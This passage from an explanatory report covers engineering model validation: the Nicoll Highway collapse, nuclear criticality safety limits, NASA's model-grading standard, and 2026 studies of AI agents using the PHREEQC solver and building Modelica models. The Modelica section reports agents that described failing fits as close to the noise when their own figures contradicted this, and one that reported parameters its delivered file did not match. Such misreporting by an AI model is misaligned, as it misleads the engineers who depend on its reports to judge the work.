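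The designers overestimated how much force a connection could take. The builders also left out some of the splays, which are angled pieces that spread a strut's force over a longer stretch of waler. By Davies's account, this raised the load on the connection by about 30%. The connection had about half the strength it needed. In February 2004, after stiffening plates at some connections buckled in a neighbouring section, the contractor switched to C-shaped steel channels. These had a similar capacity, but when overloaded they gave way sideways and suddenly lost most of their strength.

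On 20 April the connections at the ninth level failed first. The eighth level took the extra load for some hours and then failed too, and without the support of these two levels the walls collapsed.

An engineer at the British meeting asked Davies whether the connections would have caused the collapse even if the designers had used the right soil strength. Davies thought that a conventional undrained analysis, with the usual safety factors, would have led to thicker and deeper walls and stronger struts at the eighth level. Such a structure, he thought, could have survived a failure at the ninth. If he is right, the connections started the collapse, and the error in the soil model removed the safety margin that could have stopped it.

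David Hight, the contractor's expert, disputed that the design errors made the collapse inevitable. The measured strut loads had not changed much after the ninth-level connections first yielded, so he argued that something else must have set off the final failure. He proposed vertical movement between the wall panels and the posts that held up the struts, which would have forced the connections sideways. This may well explain the timing, but Method A was still unsuitable for the clay and the connections were still too weak.

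### The warnings

About three months before the collapse, a university professor advising the Land Transport Authority said that the designers should have used Method B. The designers replied that wall movements measured nearby during the early stages of digging supported Method A. Like the claim that Crater was conservative, their argument relied on agreement under mild conditions, and Method A's error grew with each stage of digging. The authority's senior technical staff backed the professor, but senior managers did nothing.

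The walls then moved further than predicted, and the contractor recalibrated the model to the measured movements, a process called back-analysis. Done honestly, this can reveal a faulty model. At the section that collapsed, Endicott writes, engineers twice reduced the soil strength until the computed maximum deflection matched the measured one, and each time they relaxed the alarm level. The adjusted model did not match the curvature of the wall, which indicated that the concrete was bending beyond its elastic limit. It also predicted rising forces in the struts while the instruments recorded falling ones. The Singapore government's summary of the inquiry says back-analysis turned "from a benign tool to a treacherous contrivance" when it was used in this way to justify carrying on.

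The strut alarms had a simpler flaw. They were set to go off only if a force was too high. One strut at the ninth level lost 80% of its initial load within an hour of installation, and its readings never passed 35% of the design value, so it was barely supporting the wall. Experts for both sides later agreed that the strut readings were reliable only as trends. On the last morning, with steel already buckling, the site engineer checked the monitoring system and was reassured that every force was below its alarm level.

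According to Singapore's National Library Board (2004), workers had heard strange noises from the struts at about 9 a.m. and left the pit. Some went back in at 2 p.m. to stabilise the steel with cement. Nobody had issued a stop-work order. The inquiry concluded that the collapse was preventable and blamed the builder.

### Permitted inputs and a wrong option

PLAXIS accepted every input and solved its equations correctly. A friction angle of 24 degrees and zero cohesion are ordinary values for soft clay, so a wrapper that checked each input separately would have accepted them. A range check on the resulting strength could also have missed the error. The 32 kPa in the illustrative case is within the 20 to 40 kPa that Ng gives for the clay at the site, but the clay's strength rises with depth, so the value looks wrong only when compared with a measurement from the same depth.

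Endicott notes that the manual recommended Method A, so reading the documentation would not have helped. He concludes that users must check that a manual's recommendation applies to their own problem. That is a demanding standard for an agent, which may have little other information. At least one agent has since chosen the wrong equations for a reactor model and still obtained a converged result.

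Banning Method A would be too crude a remedy. In stiff clay that has carried much heavier loads in the past, shearing tends to push the grains apart, and the method can underestimate strength instead of overestimating it. Deriving undrained strength from effective stress is not always a mistake either. *Re-Analysis of Deep Excavation Collapse Using a Generalized Effective Stress Soil Model* (2010) did so with MIT-E3, a more advanced soil model, and matched the measured wall deflections and strut loads reasonably well, using parameters from high-quality laboratory tests that became available only after the inquiry. The Nicoll Highway analysis was unsound because it combined soft clay, undrained loading, the Mohr-Coulomb model and strength entered as c′ and φ′. A wrapper could test for those four conditions together, then list the model's implied strength at each depth next to the field measurements.

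After the collapse, Singapore's building regulator ordered an immediate check of all uses of PLAXIS, and the Land Transport Authority began requiring both a drained and an undrained analysis of each deep excavation. Endicott describes a later project whose designer ran both, plus a more sophisticated analysis that tracked the flow of water through the soil. The results of this third analysis differed from those of the drained one, which led to a formal dispute over the difference. Days before the hearing, overseas experts found that the designer had given these two analyses different boundary conditions, which nobody had noticed for several years.

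## How nuclear and space engineers write down a validity range

At the Nicoll Highway, users had to judge for themselves whether the manual's recommendation suited their clay. Nuclear criticality safety and spaceflight have written rules for that judgment, which require engineers to compare a planned calculation with the tests behind the software before they rely on the result. Nuclear engineers use the comparison to set a numerical limit, and NASA uses it to give the decision-maker a set of grades.

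### A limit for the chain reaction

Nuclear criticality safety means preventing accidental chain reactions wherever people store, process or move uranium and plutonium. Engineers compute the neutron multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation of the reaction divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k equals 1, when the system is critical.

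Morey, Tripp and colleagues count nine enrichment and fuel plants licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in their summary paper, *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology*. These plants rely on criticality safety evaluations to show that their material will stay subcritical, even in credible accidents. The NRC's full guide of the same title dates from 2001 and sets out a procedure for validating the calculation methods.

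Engineers start with experiments in which people brought real material to the critical point, so the true k is 1. They model each experiment with the code they plan to use. The average computed k minus 1 is the bias. An average of 0.995 gives a bias of −0.005, which means that the code makes these systems look slightly safer than they are. The highest k that the engineers may accept, called the upper safety limit (USL), is then

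USL = 1 + bias − uncertainty in the bias − subcritical margin − extrapolation margin.

With a bias of −0.005, an uncertainty of 0.008 and a margin of 0.05, the limit is 1 − 0.005 − 0.008 − 0.05 = 0.937. The extrapolation margin is zero as long as the planned system resembles the experiments. If it doesn't, and the engineers add 0.01, the limit falls to 0.927.

A result passes if k plus twice its statistical uncertainty is below the limit. Suppose a run gives k = 0.930 with an uncertainty of 0.001, for a total of 0.932. This passes close to the experiments, where the limit is 0.937, but fails further away, where it is 0.927, because the procedure lowers the limit on k as distance from the experiments increases.

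The NRC sets 0.02 as the smallest permissible subcritical margin, and each site must justify the margin it chooses. The NRC also forbids credit for a positive bias, so if a code overestimates k on average, engineers must set the bias to zero. The Columbia team discounted Crater's prediction because the formula usually overestimated damage, and a rule like this would have stopped them from doing so.

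An average can hide a bias that changes with conditions. NRC works through 25 experiments with varying ratios of hydrogen atoms to uranium-235 atoms. (Hydrogen slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to cause fission.) The average computed k is 0.99983, so the code looks almost perfect. But computed k falls steadily as the ratio rises, and a straight line fitted to the values gives a different limit at each ratio.

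| Hydrogen atoms per uranium-235 atom | k from the fitted line, capped at 1 | Upper safety limit, with a margin of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | 1.0000 | 0.9565 |
| 422 | 0.9976 | 0.9546 |
| 614 | 0.9921 | 0.9472 |
| 972 | 0.9819 | 0.9315 |

Pooling all 25 experiments and ignoring the trend would give a single limit of 0.9556. At a ratio of 972, that limit is too high by 0.024, which is more than the whole subcritical margin. The example also has no experiments between 614 and 972, and the guide calls for more data in gaps like this.

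### The area of applicability

The limit holds only within the "area of applicability", nuclear engineers' term for a validity range. The materials, geometry and neutron energies of the experiments define this area. A table in the guide lists how closely an experiment must match the planned system. If the planned system's uranium is 90% uranium-235, the experiments can use uranium at 80% to 100%, but at 4% the difference can be at most 1.5 percentage points. The hydrogen ratio should agree within 20%, and the density of a surrounding reflector within 25%. The fuel should have the same physical form, such as metal or solution, and engineers must justify any exception.

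Experienced specialists agreed on these tolerances and none would have accepted looser ones, so NRC describes them as conservative. Each tolerance bounds a single parameter, so the tolerances have the same weakness as separate limits on a wing's speed and angle. The guide does tell engineers to check that the experiments spread across the whole range and do not cluster at its ends.

The area of applicability also includes the code's settings. In a safety calculation, engineers may use only the boundary conditions, approximations and other options that they have validated. A rule like this would have caught the wrong option in Method A, where every number was ordinary.

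### Measuring similarity with c_k

Tolerances on materials and shapes are an indirect test of whether an experiment is relevant. *Validation of keff Calculations for Extended BWR Burnup Credit* (Marshall, Clarity and Bowman, 2018) gives the direct requirement that the measured systems be neutronically similar to the planned one. In 2001 the NRC noted that Oak Ridge National Laboratory was developing more advanced techniques for assessing this similarity. The techniques have since matured enough that the NRC published a guide to them in April 2025, *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation*.

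The central quantity is the similarity index c_k. Its use assumes that most of the bias comes from errors in the nuclear data, the measured probabilities that a neutron will cause fission, scatter or be absorbed. If two systems depend on the same data in the same way, an error in the data will shift k in both, so the bias found in one will also apply to the other.

For each system, a code computes a list S of sensitivities: the percentage change in k for a 1% change in each piece of data. A matrix C holds the uncertainties in the data and the correlations between them. For systems A and B,

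c_k = S_A C S_Bᵀ / √[(S_A C S_Aᵀ)(S_B C S_Bᵀ)].

This is a correlation coefficient. A value of 1 means that errors in the data would make k for the experiment and k for the planned system change together, and a value of 0 means that the experiment provides no information about the planned system's bias.

In an invented example with two pieces of data, the first has an uncertainty of 0.5% and the second 1%, and their errors are independent.

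| System | Sensitivity to first datum | Sensitivity to second datum | c_k with the planned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned system | 0.30 | −0.20 | 1 |
| Experiment 1 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.96 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |

The data uncertainties produce the same total uncertainty in k, 0.25%, in all three systems. But k in experiment 2 does not depend on the second datum, so the experiment could agree perfectly with the code even if an error in that datum made the prediction for the planned system wrong. Engineers commonly treat two systems as similar if their c_k is 0.9 or more, and as marginal if it is between 0.8 and 0.9. These thresholds are conventions and do not mark any physical change.

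c_k deals with the problem of combinations better than a table of bounds, because it compares whole systems. It is blind to mistakes in the input file, though. If an agent enters the wrong enrichment, the code will compute sensitivities for the wrong system, and may find excellent benchmarks for it.

### Leaving the area

Engineers may extrapolate beyond the experimental range, but the requirements increase with distance. The NRC considers an extension of 5 to 10% a large one that normally needs an extra margin. Beyond about 10%, engineers should add experiments and redo the validation. If suitable experiments don't exist, they must give a detailed technical argument for the extension and for the size of the margin.

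To choose the margin, engineers vary only the parameter they are extrapolating and see how the bias changes. In the guide's example, a plant handles uranyl nitrate solution, but the available experiments used uranium oxyfluoride. Engineers calculate k for both solutions to see how much it depends on the difference. These calculations cover a region without measurements, so the guide also calls for engineering judgment. It warns that even its suggested extrapolation distances may not always be safe.

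### NASA's eleven grades

Criticality engineers have to keep a single output, k, below 1. NASA's models predict many different things, from trajectories to fuel sloshing, so no single formula could serve them all. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* grew out of the Columbia accident, through a 2004 NASA report on how the accident board's findings applied to the rest of the agency. NASA issued an interim standard in 2006 and the first full version in 2008. The current revision, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024.

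NASA now grades a model in two stages. The first assesses the model when its developers release it, on five factors: the origin and quality of the data behind it, verification, validation, technical review, and the management of its development. The second assesses each use of the model, on six factors: how well the proposed use fits the permitted uses, the origin of the inputs, uncertainty, sensitivity to small changes, technical review, and the management of the work. Each factor gets a level from 0 to 4, with no partial credit. Two of the factors directly concern the validity range.

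| Level | Validation of the tool | Fit of the proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs agree with measurements on the real system, across its full operating range | Inside the validated region and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | All important outputs agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment | Inside the verified region, with minor differences from earlier uses |
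| 2 | Some important outputs agree with measurements on a similar system | Inside the limits where the program produces results, with moderate differences |
| 1 | The concept is sound, without comparison with measurements | Right type of model and acceptable assumptions, but a first use or a very different one |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

Keeping the stages separate is useful for agents. A fixed-density solver could earn level 3 for validation at low speeds and still get 0 for fit when an agent applies it to the instrument pod at Mach 0.8, because the assumption of constant density is unacceptable there. Developers could store the tool's five grades in a wrapper once, but somebody has to work out the other six for every new use, and an agent makes that work easy to skip.

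NASA does not require any particular level; each project sets its own thresholds and reports where it falls short. The agency warns against combining the grades, so that good paperwork cannot make up for missing validation. The grades measure how rigorous the work was, not whether the results are correct. In slides about the first version, NASA (2010) stressed that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility" and assesses the processes that affect it.

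Along with the result, analysts must give the decision-maker its uncertainty and explain how they estimated it, or state plainly that they have no estimate. They must disclose violated assumptions, exceeded limits, error messages, known defects and failed acceptance criteria, each with at least a rough estimate of its effect. They also report both sets of grades, the findings of any reviews, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. A placard on an out-of-range result must give the type of limit, how far the run exceeded it, and the likely consequences for the answer. The note on Boeing's Crater slide gave the type of limit and how far the run exceeded it, but in place of the likely consequences, the slide's title referred to "conservatism".

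### When the operator is an agent

The 2008 version graded the qualifications of the people involved as one of its eight factors. The current version does not, but analysts must still report the education, training and experience of a model's developers and operators to the decision-maker. Qualifications are also on NASA's list of topics for the risk assessment. NASA defines "formal training" as a course with an instructor, at least as deep as a semester of advanced university study.

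None of this carries over well to a language model. It may have been trained on every textbook in the field, but an account of its training would reveal little about whether it will pick the right solver. Criticality safety suggests a more useful approach, because its validation in effect tests the user along with the code. The NRC points out that an inexperienced user can change the bias by modelling the experiments badly, and therefore wants trained staff to do the modelling.

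Engineers could test an agent the same way by giving it written descriptions of benchmark experiments, having it write the input files, and computing the bias and scatter from its runs. Its mistakes would then widen the uncertainty and lower the limit. A reviewer would still have to read the files, because an incorrect file can give a k near 1 by luck.

NRC also has a formula for how confidence depends on the number of tests when data do not follow a normal distribution. With n experiments, the confidence that 95% of all cases lie above the lowest observed value is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so 95% confidence takes 59 experiments. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's set-ups. An agent that got 5% of them wrong would have less than a 5% chance of completing 59 independent cases without an error. Ruling out a 1% error rate with the same confidence would take 299 cases without an error.

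A fair test would need altered or unpublished cases, because a widely used international handbook includes sample input files with many of its benchmark descriptions, and an agent may have seen the answers in training. The result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Setting up 299 uranium solution cases correctly doesn't show that an agent can set up plutonium metal cases, so the agent has its own area of applicability.

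Nuclear sites must repeat verification and validation when they change the code, and the NRC recommends periodic runs against a standard set of results to confirm that the output has not changed. By the same logic, a new version of the agent's language model, instructions or wrapper should trigger a new test, even if the solver is unchanged.

NASA's recommended training topics include the tool's limits of operation and how to recognise unrealistic results. This suggests a second kind of test, in which an examiner gives the agent finished runs with planted errors, including some well-converged runs, and counts how many it accepts.

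### What the 2025 and 2026 guidance covers

NASA's 2026 handbook has no specific procedure for agents, and a project could reasonably argue either that the standard covers them or that it doesn't. The handbook applies the standard where AI plays a significant role in generating results that predict how a real system will respond. An agent that chooses the equations and writes the input file clearly plays such a role. But the handbook also states that the standard may apply less to chatbots and other generative tools that support the work, and refers users to AI evaluation criteria from elsewhere. It recommends telling reviewers and decision-makers about the risk of using AI, and warns that commercial AI tools can raise export-control problems.

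The NRC's 2025 guide is about measuring similarity between systems. It makes the choice of benchmarks more rigorous, but an engineer or an agent still has to describe the planned system correctly first.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

A full assessment of every rough model would be excessive, so NASA bases the rigour it demands on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the model. A model is a clear candidate for the whole standard if it is the only evidence for a decision and the consequences would be moderate or worse. The project can choose whether to apply the standard when ample tests of the real system also support the decision, even if the consequences would be catastrophic.

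Users of ASME V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for models of medical devices, first define the question they want to answer and the "context of use", meaning the model's exact role in answering it. They then judge the risk from the same two considerations and set the required evidence to match. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends a similar risk-based approach for simulations that manufacturers submit with their devices. According to NASA, V&V 40 adapted several concepts from NASA's standard.

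This approach takes less work than a fixed rule and is consistent with the idea that a validity range depends on the use. It is harder for an agent to follow, because the agent can't tell the risk from a bare request or an input file. Either the agent has to ask about the risk, or the wrapper has to require that information before the run.

### Cost and machine-readability

Engineers have good reasons to resist rules like these. NASA's standard has 43 requirements, and its explanatory handbook is 175 pages long. According to a 2010 NASA account, five of the agency's ten centres did not agree with adopting the standard when asked in 2008. For nuclear engineers, the main expense is the experiments, which need fissile material and a specialised facility. They have also long had too few suitable measurements for spent fuel, which contains many fission products.

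Sharing and reusing evidence reduces the work of validation. One well-documented experiment can serve every site with a similar system, and a site can reuse its validation as long as its code and operations stay the same. NASA lets projects drop requirements with approval and cite existing documents as evidence. These practices don't help much in fields without shared measurements, and most areas where agents now run solvers probably lack them.

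The other objection is that the rules were written for people. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) publishes the main US standard on criticality validation, ANSI/ANS-8.24. ANS (2017) traces it to a 1975 standard, and ANS (2023) lists the 2017 edition as current. It is for sale as a printed book or a PDF, so an agent may not have the text. Even with the text, only some of the rules in these regimes are easy to turn into code.

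| Rule | Could a wrapper check it? |
|---|---|
| k plus twice its uncertainty is below the limit | Yes, in one line |
| Enrichment and hydrogen ratio match the experiments | Yes, once someone has entered the experiments' values |
| c_k is above a threshold | Yes, with an extra sensitivity calculation |
| Code options match those in the validation | Mostly, by comparing input files |
| A different physical form of fuel has a justification | It can check that one exists, but not that it is sound |
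| A placard gives the consequences of exceeding a limit | Same problem |

Criticality engineers have already automated much of this. Los Alamos National Laboratory's Whisper program uses c_k to select benchmarks for a user's case and computes a limit from them. *Using Whisper to Support Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation ANSI/ANS-8.24 Requirements and Recommendations* (Alwin, Brown and Rising, 2021) matches Whisper's functions to the standard's requirements on choosing benchmarks, computing bias and margins, judging whether the validation is adequate, and documenting it. It lists Whisper as supporting only portions of the subcritical margin, so engineers must still supply the rest.

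NASA's standard recommends designing user interfaces that keep a model within its limits of operation. This recommendation was written for human users, but a wrapper is an agent's interface to a solver and can enforce the same limits.

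## PHREEQC and Modelica: agents that answer or build models for themselves

The nuclear and space rules assume that somebody will run the validated program. An agent can instead answer from memory or write its own model, neither of which has the program's record of tests. Two studies from 2026 give some evidence of how well this works. In one, language models answered questions about water chemistry with and without an established solver. In the other, agents had to build and calibrate models of machines.

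### Water chemistry with and without the solver

PHREEQC is an open-source solver for the chemistry of water. Researchers and consultants use it to study problems such as polluted groundwater and mineral scale in geothermal wells. The user enters the composition and temperature of the water and the minerals or gases in contact with it. PHREEQC then uses reaction constants from a database to compute the water's acidity, the amount of each dissolved substance, and how much of each mineral dissolves or precipitates.

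*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Experts in water chemistry wrote the questions from 21 simulated scenarios and chose wrong options that would look plausible to anyone who hadn't run the simulation. Each model answered in three ways: with a letter straight away, after reasoning step by step, and as an agent that wrote a PHREEQC input file, ran it and read the output, with at most 24 steps per question. A missing answer counted as wrong. The agents worked with two different wrappers, so the table has two columns for PHREEQC.

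| Model | Direct answer | Longer reasoning | PHREEQC, outline of output | PHREEQC, output pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 38.0% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 43.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.5% | 40.5% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

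The direct answers were poor, given that blind guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4 chose option B for 109 of the 200 questions, although B was right for only 47. Longer reasoning changed the scores by between −4 and +8 percentage points. Sonnet gained 6 points while writing 140 times as much text, and GPT-5.1 lost 4 while writing 29 times as much. This is not very surprising, because the answer comes from solving many equations at once with constants from a database that the model cannot access, and longer reasoning does not supply them.

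These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The benchmark also favors agents that use PHREEQC, because the answer key is PHREEQC's own output. An answer that described real groundwater more accurately than PHREEQC's would lose marks. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can get PHREEQC's answer, not whether that answer holds for real water. Zhang and colleagues also did not test an agent that writes its own chemistry program, which would have been harder to beat than an agent with no tools.

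### Answers lost with the solver

Each model also got some questions wrong with PHREEQC that it had answered correctly without it. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the answers of the five stronger models into kept (right both times), lost (right only without PHREEQC) and gained (right only with it). The counts below are for the outline wrapper.

| Model | Right without PHREEQC | Kept | Lost | Losses expected by chance | Gained |
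|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 70 | 14 | 14 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 64 | 10 | 12 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 35 | 19 | 15 | 110 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 31 | 24 | 25 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 46 | 32 | 36 | 62 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that using the tool turned some of the models' existing ability into errors, but the column of expected losses suggests that chance could explain the lost correct answers. Opus got 16.5% of all the questions wrong with PHREEQC. If its earlier success on a question had no bearing on its later success, it would miss about 14 of the 84 questions it had earlier answered correctly, and it did miss 14. Across the five models, the same calculation gives about 102 losses, and the actual number is 99.

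Many of the "lost" answers were probably lucky guesses. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 had 54 and 55 right answers without the solver, when guessing would have given about 50. Agents' answers also vary between runs. Over four runs with the outline wrapper, GPT-5.1 got 118 of the 200 questions right in some runs and wrong in others. Some of the losses may still be real, especially for Opus, which clearly had some knowledge of the chemistry. But the counts are weak evidence that a model should rely on its memory over the solver.

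### Two wrappers for one solver

Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that did worse with PHREEQC than without it, and only with the outline wrapper. That wrapper saved the solver's output to a file and gave the agent a list of section headings with line numbers. The agent had to request the lines it wanted, and each request used one of its 24 steps. The other wrapper put up to 100,000 characters of output directly into the conversation.

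With the outline, Gemini typically made nine file requests per question, which used up steps it needed to finish, and it ran out of steps on 117 of the 200 questions. With the output pasted in, it made two requests and ran out on 57. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 47 times out of 50 with the outline and 94 out of 102 with the output pasted in. Those may have been the easier questions, so the 94% accuracy with the outline is not a fair estimate of its accuracy on the rest.

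The outline cut the text that the three strongest models had to read by 11 to 57% and slightly raised their scores, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 7.5 to 9.5 points lower with it.

An agent's score depends on the program that runs it as well as on the model and the wrapper. On a sample of 50 questions, Sonnet scored 80% in the researchers' own program and 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.4 scored higher in OpenAI's Codex (86%) than in the researchers' program (72%), though the reasoning setting also differed.

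### Input files that ran and were wrong

An expert reviewed the 55 questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong with the outline wrapper. PHREEQC had failed to run in only three. In 35 cases the input file ran but set up the wrong problem, and the expert classed 33 of these as high-confidence errors. In another 12 the right answer was in the output, but the agent did not use it. So even with the right tool, about one question in six ended in a silent error in the input file.

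Opus made subtler mistakes of the same type in an earlier review. Water as a whole carries no electric charge, and a PHREEQC user can add the keyword "charge" to make the program adjust the pH until the charges balance. Opus sometimes left the keyword out, so PHREEQC kept the pH in the input file instead of computing it. As with Method A at the Nicoll Highway, the mistake was a wrong option in an input whose numbers were all permissible.

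GPT-5.2 had particular difficulty with kinetic reactions, which are modelled over time. It seemed not to recognise the rate laws already in the database and sometimes made up its own, which the expert called nonsensical. PHREEQC then solved these invented laws correctly. An agent can therefore replace the tested part of a tool with its own guess while still calling the tool, and a log that records only whether PHREEQC ran would not show the substitution.

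### Agents that build their own models

Often no established model exists. A company designing a new electric drive, for example, has to commission one. Frochte and Schmidt (2026) gave agents that job in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*. The agents worked in Modelica, an open language in which engineers describe a machine by connecting ready-made components such as springs, resistors and gears. A compiler collects the components' equations and a solver integrates them. The solver and the components are well established, but the assembled model is new.

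Each agent received a short description of a device, recordings of its behaviour and their noise level. It had to work out the structure, fit the unknown parameters, and deliver a model file with a report of the model's errors. Four of the five devices were simulated: a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, a motor with a flywheel, and a battery-driven drive train. For these, Frochte and Schmidt generated the recordings from a hidden reference model and added noise. The fifth was a real switching magnet with laboratory measurements. Each run was a single attempt without feedback.

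For the simulated devices, they compared a model's typical error with the noise,

r = RMSE / σ,

where RMSE is the root-mean-square difference between model and recording, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A perfect model has an r of about 1, because it cannot predict the noise. If the model also has a systematic error b, independent of the noise, then r² is about (σ² + b²)/σ². Frochte and Schmidt accepted a model if r was at most √2, or 1.41, which means that its systematic error was no larger than the noise.

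The study started with sixteen language models and dropped seven that had not met the threshold once after three tasks. The other nine succeeded in 85 of their 138 runs on the simulated devices. Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, both newer than any model in the PHREEQC benchmark, solved all four tasks every time. Agents can do this work, at least for devices close to textbook examples.

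Five of the 53 unsolved runs produced no model that could be graded, and 48 produced a model whose error was too large. Of these 48 models, 42 already exceeded the error threshold on the recordings that the agents had used for fitting. The other six fitted those recordings but failed on new data. In two of the 42, the agent had left the starting values in the model file. One of these two came with a report that listed parameters within 0.1% of the true ones, but the delivered file had an error 750 times the noise. The remaining 40 models had a median error of 3.6 times the noise on the recordings used for fitting.

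### Delivering a model with a known error

Frochte and Schmidt compared those 40 deliveries with what the agents wrote about them. One run ended before the agent finished. In the other 39, the agent listed its error for every fitting experiment, so it only had to divide these errors by the noise.

- In 23 runs the agent mentioned an error above the noise or a limitation of the model, and delivered it anyway, often blaming the noise or the component library.
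- In 11 it described the fit as close to the noise when its own numbers contradicted this. One agent reported an error of 0.858 amperes against noise of 0.5, a factor of 1.72, and wrote that "all RMSE values sit at or just above the noise floor".
- In four it gave the numbers without comment.
- In one it reported errors below the threshold, but the delivered file exceeded it.

Calling all of this concealment would be unfair, because the task gave the noise level without specifying how close was close enough, and 23 of the agents disclosed a problem. An engineer would have seen these warnings by reading the reports carefully, but not by looking only for a finished model.

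Frochte and Schmidt then repeated some of the worst cases with the threshold written into the task. Thirteen of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine on the original text. In 23 of the 24, the agent compared its errors with the threshold, and no agent described a failing fit as close to the noise. The researchers had picked these cases because the agents had failed them, so the size of the improvement would not carry over to other tasks. But one added sentence gave the agents an explicit criterion for judging their fits, and a request could state validity ranges in the same way.

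However, the agents could not tell from the threshold what was wrong. On the spring and the sled, the usual cause was how they fed the recorded force into the simulation. The real force jumped from one value to another, but 17 of the 22 agents that delivered a poor fit had joined the recorded points with straight lines, which turned each jump into a ramp and delayed it. None of the 38 successful agents did this. The fitting program then distorted the physical parameters to make up for the delay, and eight runs by three different language models ended up with a mass about 1.05% too low. Fitting can hide an error by moving it into a parameter, and the contractor's back-analysis at the Nicoll Highway had the same weakness.

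### A motor that creates energy

One of the accepted models, which described the drive train, was physically impossible because over 20 seconds it drew 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy. Its error was only 1.03 times the noise, and it also passed five further experiments that no agent had seen.

In a motor of this kind, the torque is a constant times the current, and the voltage that the turning motor generates is a constant times its speed. Both equations contain the same constant k, so electrical power in equals mechanical power out. The Modelica library has a component with exactly these two equations and a single k. The agent built the coupling from simpler blocks instead, and fitted a torque constant kₜ of 1.158 and a voltage constant kₑ of 0.614. The ratio of power out to power in is then

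kₜiω / (kₑωi) = kₜ/kₑ ≈ 1.89,

where i is the current and ω the speed.

More data of the same kind would not have exposed the error. The current i follows

L·di/dt = U − Ri − kₑω,

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance. Dividing U, R, L and kₑ all by 1.89 leaves the current unchanged, and the torque depends only on kₜ, so every recorded curve stays the same. A check of power in against power out finds the problem at once.

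This happened in one of the 68 models with such a coupling, written by the smallest language model in the study. Sixty-four used the library component, where the energy balance holds automatically. The other four rebuilt it. Three of those kept a single constant, while this one had the right equations but lacked the link between them. The case is rare, but it shows what an agent can lose by rebuilding a tested part.

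### Changing the device

Engineers usually want a model to predict how an unbuilt design will behave. Frochte and Schmidt tested this by increasing one property, such as the mass, of each of the three simpler devices by 50% and making the same change in the delivered models. All 39 accepted models of the spring and the motor still met the threshold, but only 6 of 19 did for the sled, because the original recordings were not enough to determine the friction.

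They also fitted "black-box" models, which reproduce the recordings with general-purpose equations that don't represent parts of the device. One of these matched the spring's original data about as well as the agents' models did, but every black-box model missed by a factor of about a hundred or more on the changed devices. The comparison is a little unfair to the black-box models because they have no mass to adjust. When the researchers translated the spring's black-box model back into a mass, a spring and a damper, it passed too, but that translation added the physical structure the black box had left out.

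In the magnet case, good behaviour alone was not enough to tell whether a model would transfer. The magnet's builder could not tell two of the delivered models apart by their curves. After reading their structure, he would have adapted one to a new geometry but refitted the other, because its lengths and areas matched no dimension of the device.

### Hurricane forecasts, where the replacement won

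Weather forecasting is the best case for replacing a solver with a learned model. Traditional hurricane models solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's model was trained on past weather instead, and by 2025 it was outperforming the traditional models.

According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature* that August, the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind extent are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. The model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible versions of one storm.

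The same is true of live forecasts. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) gives preliminary figures for 13 Atlantic storms. At five days ahead, DeepMind's model was off by an average of 165 nautical miles, and the main US physics model by 360. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center found that DeepMind's model beat all other computer models over the whole 2025 season, for both path and strength.

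The center's forecasters now act on DeepMind's model. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, they followed it over several physics models that disagreed, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. The physics models had at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida, as the AI model had predicted. One storm is weak evidence, and the center's science officer told Freedman that performance over a season matters more.

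This was possible because DeepMind trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and nearly 5,000 past storms, and because forecasts are constantly checked. The error in a five-day forecast is known five days later, and the center has a standard procedure for scoring forecasts, which DeMaria (2024) applied to early AI weather models. Meteorologists told KJZZ that they don't know why the AI model gets a forecast right or wrong. They can still rely on it because they know how often it has been right.

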